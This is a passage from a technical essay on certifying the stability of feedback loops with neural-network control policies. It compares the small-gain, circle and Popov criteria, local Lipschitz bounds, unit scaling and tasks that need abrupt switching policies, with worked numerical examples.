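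Popov's limit can differ from the limit for linear policies. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that a loop is stable with every nonlinear policy between two lines if it is stable with every linear policy between them. In later counterexamples, the loop has a stable equilibrium but can also oscillate indefinitely. Testing the linear policies therefore doesn't prove that the loop is stable with a neural network whose graph lies between the two lines.

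### The policies that set each limit

If the sign of the policy's response is unknown, the small-gain condition is not conservative for this plant. Under the policy u = y, the plant's three states stay at 1 if they all start there, and under u = 1.1y they grow. Both policies respond in the destabilising direction, and a Lipschitz bound of 1.1 or more allows both.

The same holds for much more general loops. In *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, Khong and van der Schaft (2017) prove that, for certain time-varying systems, the small-gain condition is necessary to guarantee stability when only a gain limit is known for the other system in the loop. *Unified Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Robust Stability* (2018) derives the small-gain and circle theorems from a single result, which also has versions that give necessary and sufficient conditions.

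The circle criterion's limit of 4 is exact for policies that may have memory. Consider a controller whose output follows

dp/dt = 4y − p.

Multiplying the controller equation ṗ = 4y − p by p shows that p(4y − p) is the rate of change of p²/2. If the controller starts from rest, the integral of p(4y − p) is never negative, so the controller satisfies the circle criterion's constraint when it is integrated over time. But the controller, which has the same form as an ordinary smoothing filter on a sensor, adds a fourth lag to the loop. At ω = 1, each lag divides the wave's amplitude by √2 and delays the wave by 45 degrees. Together, the four lags divide the amplitude by 4 and invert the wave. The controller's factor of 4 restores the amplitude, so the oscillation never dies out.

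*Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) constructs such destabilising components for linear time-invariant systems in general, and concludes that an IQC test is not conservative if the loop must remain stable with every component that satisfies the constraint.

For a policy without memory that may change over time, the true limit lies between 4 and 6. A controller that alternates between u = −6y for 1.4 seconds and u = 0 for 1.1 seconds produces an oscillation that grows by 2.8% every cycle, although each policy is stable on its own. The circle criterion is therefore conservative here by less than a third.

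| What is known about the policy | Test | Certified limit | A loop that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its Lipschitz bound | small gain | 1 | u = y holds any constant output |
| Pushes back, may have memory | circle | 4 | a policy with a one-second lag oscillates at 4 |
| Pushes back, no memory, may change | circle | 4 | switching between 0 and −6y |
| Pushes back, no memory, fixed | Popov | 8 | u = −8y oscillates |

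### What the higher limits cost

Popov's test doesn't apply while the policy is still learning, since each update can replace the function φ and so change the area Φ. In the switching example, turning the policy u = −6y back on when the output is y raises Φ from 0 to 3y². The stability argument assumes that only the motion of the output can increase Φ, but here the switching increases it too. If training stops after a finite number of updates, the total added to Φ is finite and the state still converges afterwards, but the bound on how far it strays in the meantime grows with every update.

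The higher limits also require the delay to be small, whereas the small-gain condition guarantees stability for any delay. The closed loop with u = −4y becomes unstable if the delay exceeds 0.38 seconds, and the loop with u = −7y does so if it exceeds 0.05 seconds. Using the higher limits therefore requires either bounding the delay in the hardware or including it in the plant model.

The certificate also requires a proof of the response's sign for every output that can occur, but the proof can allow the policy to push somewhat in the wrong direction. If it may do so by up to half the output, the constraint becomes (p + 0.5y)(ky − p) ≥ 0, and the circle criterion still certifies k up to 3.4. This is consistent with the gains that Jin and Lavaei obtained from derivatives that were mostly, but not entirely, of one sign.

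For this plant, knowing the sign without any limit on the slope isn't enough, because u = −9y makes the closed loop unstable. It can be enough for a passive plant, one that never gives out more energy through its input and output than it has taken in. Khong and van der Schaft argue that when a robot touches an unknown but passive environment, contact is guaranteed to be stable only if the robot is also passive at the point of contact, in the slightly stronger sense that it dissipates some energy. A designer who wants to avoid that requirement must know more about the environment.

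The circle and Popov criteria need a model of the plant at every frequency, while the small-gain condition needs one number. This requirement is manageable because the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns a condition at every frequency into one LMI. The restriction of Popov's argument to a single input and a single output is a bigger obstacle. For functions whose slope is never negative, Zames and Falb developed a wider family of multipliers than Popov's. Jin and Lavaei point out that the extension to several inputs and outputs holds only if the function is the gradient of a convex function, which a trained policy generally isn't.

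Individual neurons do have one input and one output, so these multipliers can describe the neurons inside a policy. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) develops a stability test that uses them for a loop with one ReLU and leaves loops with several ReLUs to future work. Existing tests for many ReLUs use static constraints, which relate each neuron's input and output at the same moment.

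*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes a trade-off between detail and computation. A test that describes every neuron keeps the information about how the plant and the network interact, but its matrices grow with the total number of neurons. A small-gain test has the same size for a network of any depth but discards most of that information. The paper reduces the LMI so that its size depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The small-gain condition is a special case of this reduced test, so a full search over the reduced test's unknowns can't be more conservative. The paper also gives a procedure that alternately updates the variables linking the plant to the network, which tightens the result but takes more computation.

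### Slopes in states that the loop never visits

A global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest part of the policy, wherever that is. For example, the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has a gain of 2. The policy u = 0.1x³ has slope 0.3x², which grows without limit, so it has no global Lipschitz constant and can't be certified with the small-gain condition. But between −1 and 1 the slope is at most 0.3, so the product of the gains is 0.6, and a state that starts in this interval stays there and converges to zero.

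The local constant certifies starting states up to 1.29, where the policy's slope reaches 0.5, but the true region of attraction extends to 2.24. The certified region is smaller because a Lipschitz constant bounds how much the policy's output differs between any two states, while proving convergence to zero only requires comparing each state with zero. The policy's output is 0.1x² times the state x, and this ratio reaches 0.5 at 2.24. Using the ratio instead of the slope removes all the conservatism in this example, but the resulting certificate no longer shows that any two trajectories approach each other.

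A local bound requires a proof that the state never leaves the region where the bound holds. A shrinking state can't leave an interval around zero when there is only one state variable, but a state with two variables can grow before it shrinks and so leave a disc. The two-state loop from the first section can lengthen the state by a factor of 2.12 in one step, so a trajectory that starts near the edge of a disc of radius 1 can end up well outside it. The set where the Lyapunov function x₁² + 8x₂² is at most 1 lies inside this disc, and no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. The set contains every state within 0.35 of zero, so trajectories that start there are certain to stay in the disc.

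Disturbances shrink the certified region further. If an unknown w of size at most w̄ is added to the cubic loop at every step, the state stays between −r and r when

0.5r + 0.1r³ + w̄ ≤ r.

The best choice is r = 1.29, which allows disturbances of up to 0.43. A larger region allows only smaller disturbances, because the policy is steeper there. Using the slope instead of the ratio lowers the limit to 0.25.

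This trade-off probably explains why letting the pole lean further in Wang and colleagues' cart-pole experiment didn't raise the Lipschitz test's limit of 0.014 degrees on the sensor error. Below that limit, the certified range of the pole's angle almost matched the range their attack achieved, so the test was nearly exact for very small errors. It became conservative only when larger errors brought steeper parts of the policy into the region.

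A ReLU network without biases has the same Lipschitz constant on any ball around zero as it has globally. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so every slope that occurs far from zero also occurs arbitrarily close to it. If the plant is linear, multiplying the initial state by 10 also multiplies the whole trajectory by 10. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) proves that local asymptotic stability implies global asymptotic stability for the class of loops it studies. For these policies, a designer therefore can't make the proof easier by accepting a smaller region of attraction.

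### A constant that changes with the units

A policy's Euclidean Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the state variables, although the loop's stability doesn't. Let x₁ be an angle in radians and x₂ a distance in metres, with

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t),  x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + 0.01u(t),

and let the policy be u = 0.1x₁ + 10x₂. The plant's gain is about 2 and the policy's Lipschitz constant is about 10, so the product is 20 and the small-gain condition fails by a wide margin.

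Measuring the distance in centimetres changes the 0.01 in the plant to 1 and the 10 in the policy to 0.1. The plant's gain rises to 2.83, but the policy's constant falls to 0.14. Their product is 0.4, so the condition now proves that the same loop is stable.

When distance is measured in metres, the worst case combines the action's strong effect on the angle with the policy's strong reaction to the distance. A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could react that strongly to the angle, which would make the loop unstable. The actual policy reacts strongly only to the distance, which the action barely affects. With suitable units, the constant reflects this difference.

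No choice of units is best for every policy. With distance in metres, the condition certifies responses of up to 0.5 per radian or 0.5 per metre. Switching to centimetres changes these limits to 0.35 per radian or 35 per metre, which allows much stronger reactions to distance but slightly weaker ones to the angle. Before training, a designer can compute the plant's gain for many scalings and pick one that suits the task.

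The policy's bound has to be computed in the new units, because converting the old one loses the benefit. A constant of 10 in metres only guarantees that the constant in centimetres is at most 10, which makes the product 28. For a network, dividing the x₂ column of the first weight matrix by 100 gives the weights for centimetres, and any method for bounding the network then works as before. Training on the rescaled inputs with the usual layer constraints enforces the bound.

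Jin and Lavaei's test avoids the problem, because converting a state variable to other units rescales the derivative limits and their multipliers together, so the same loops pass. But it requires a separate proven interval for every derivative.

Takase and colleagues' small-gain test on the aircraft used one fixed choice of units. Their post-training LMI can reweight the state variables through its unknown matrix P, but it also uses the network's weights. The better performance of the locally certified policy therefore can't show how much of the original performance loss was due to units.

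### Tasks that no smooth policy can do

All these remedies assume that a stabilising policy within the bound exists and that a better test would find it. Sometimes none does. For example, no continuous policy, whatever its Lipschitz constant, can bring a pendulum upright from every starting state.

To see why, suppose the pendulum is held still at an angle θ from upright, and let h(θ) be the total torque from gravity and the motor when it is released. The torque is zero at upright, and a full turn brings the pendulum back there, so h(0) and h(2π) are both zero. If the pendulum returns to upright after leaning slightly to either side, h is negative just above 0 and positive just below 2π. A continuous function can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so the torque is also zero at some angle in between, and a pendulum released at rest there stays there.

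The pendulum can avoid a second equilibrium only if the torque points the same way at every angle other than upright. A pendulum released just past upright on one side then swings all the way round before it can return. Upright is therefore not stable, because stability requires a state that starts close to stay close. Bhat and Bernstein proved in 2000 that the same obstruction applies to rotating bodies in general, including a spacecraft that must hold a chosen orientation.

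A smooth policy can still succeed from almost every start, because the second equilibrium is usually unstable. But the pendulum leaves slowly when it starts near that equilibrium. If the torque there accelerates the pendulum by 10 radians per second squared for each radian of displacement, a pendulum that starts 0.001 radians from the equilibrium takes 2.2 seconds to get half a radian away, and one that starts a millionth of a radian from it takes 4.4 seconds. A steeper policy shortens these times, but they still grow without limit as the start approaches the equilibrium.

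Tasks that reward speed also favour abrupt policies. A block on a frictionless track obeys d²x/dt² = u, where the force u must stay between −1 and 1. The fastest way to move it from rest at x = 1 to rest at x = 0 takes two seconds, with full force toward the target for the first second and full force the other way for the next. The fastest policy jumps between −1 and 1 across a curve in the plane of position and velocity, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The linear policy u = −x − 2 dx/dt has a Lipschitz constant of 2.24 and stays within the force limit from the same start, but it takes 6.6 seconds to come within 0.01 of the target.

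A larger Lipschitz bound can narrow the gap but can't close it. If the rate of change of the closed loop's state has a Lipschitz constant c, the distance from the equilibrium can't shrink faster than e^(−ct). The state can therefore approach the target but can't reach it in finite time, while the switching policy reaches it after exactly 2 seconds. The pendulum policies of Barbara and colleagues performed worse at their tightest bound, probably because of a milder form of this conflict.

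A tighter estimate of the Lipschitz constant can't help with such tasks, since the bound would correctly rule out the policies that do them well. One remedy is to certify only a region of attraction that excludes the second equilibrium. This is often enough for a pendulum that only has to stay upright.

The other remedy is to switch between policies. To lift a pendulum, one policy can choose a direction and keep it until the pendulum enters a region where a second policy provably balances it. The controller has to store this choice, because if it chose again at every observation, small sensor errors near the angle where the choice changes could repeatedly reverse the push. Letting the choice change only after the pendulum has passed that angle by more than the sensor error prevents this. The designer then has to prove that the balancing policy is stable, that the lifting policy reaches the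 balancing region from every intended start, and that the controller eventually stops switching.

The table lists the sources of conservatism. More than one can affect the same closed loop, and the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant may itself be far above the true value.

| Source of loss | Remedy | What one has to know or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bound on the network | a tighter algorithm, or layers built to have a small bound | the network's weights, or control over its design |
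| Unknown direction of the response | circle criterion, one-sided limits on derivatives | the sign of the response at every relevant state, the plant at every frequency, and a limit on delays |
| Test allows the policy to change or have memory | Popov's criterion and other multipliers | that the policy is fixed and has no memory |
| Steep slopes in states the loop never visits | local bound | a region that the state never leaves, and the largest disturbance |
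| Unsuitable units | rescaling, or a multiplier for each derivative | the policy's bound in the new units, or an interval for each derivative |
| Task that requires an abrupt policy | smaller region of attraction, or switching | which starting states matter, or that the switching ends |
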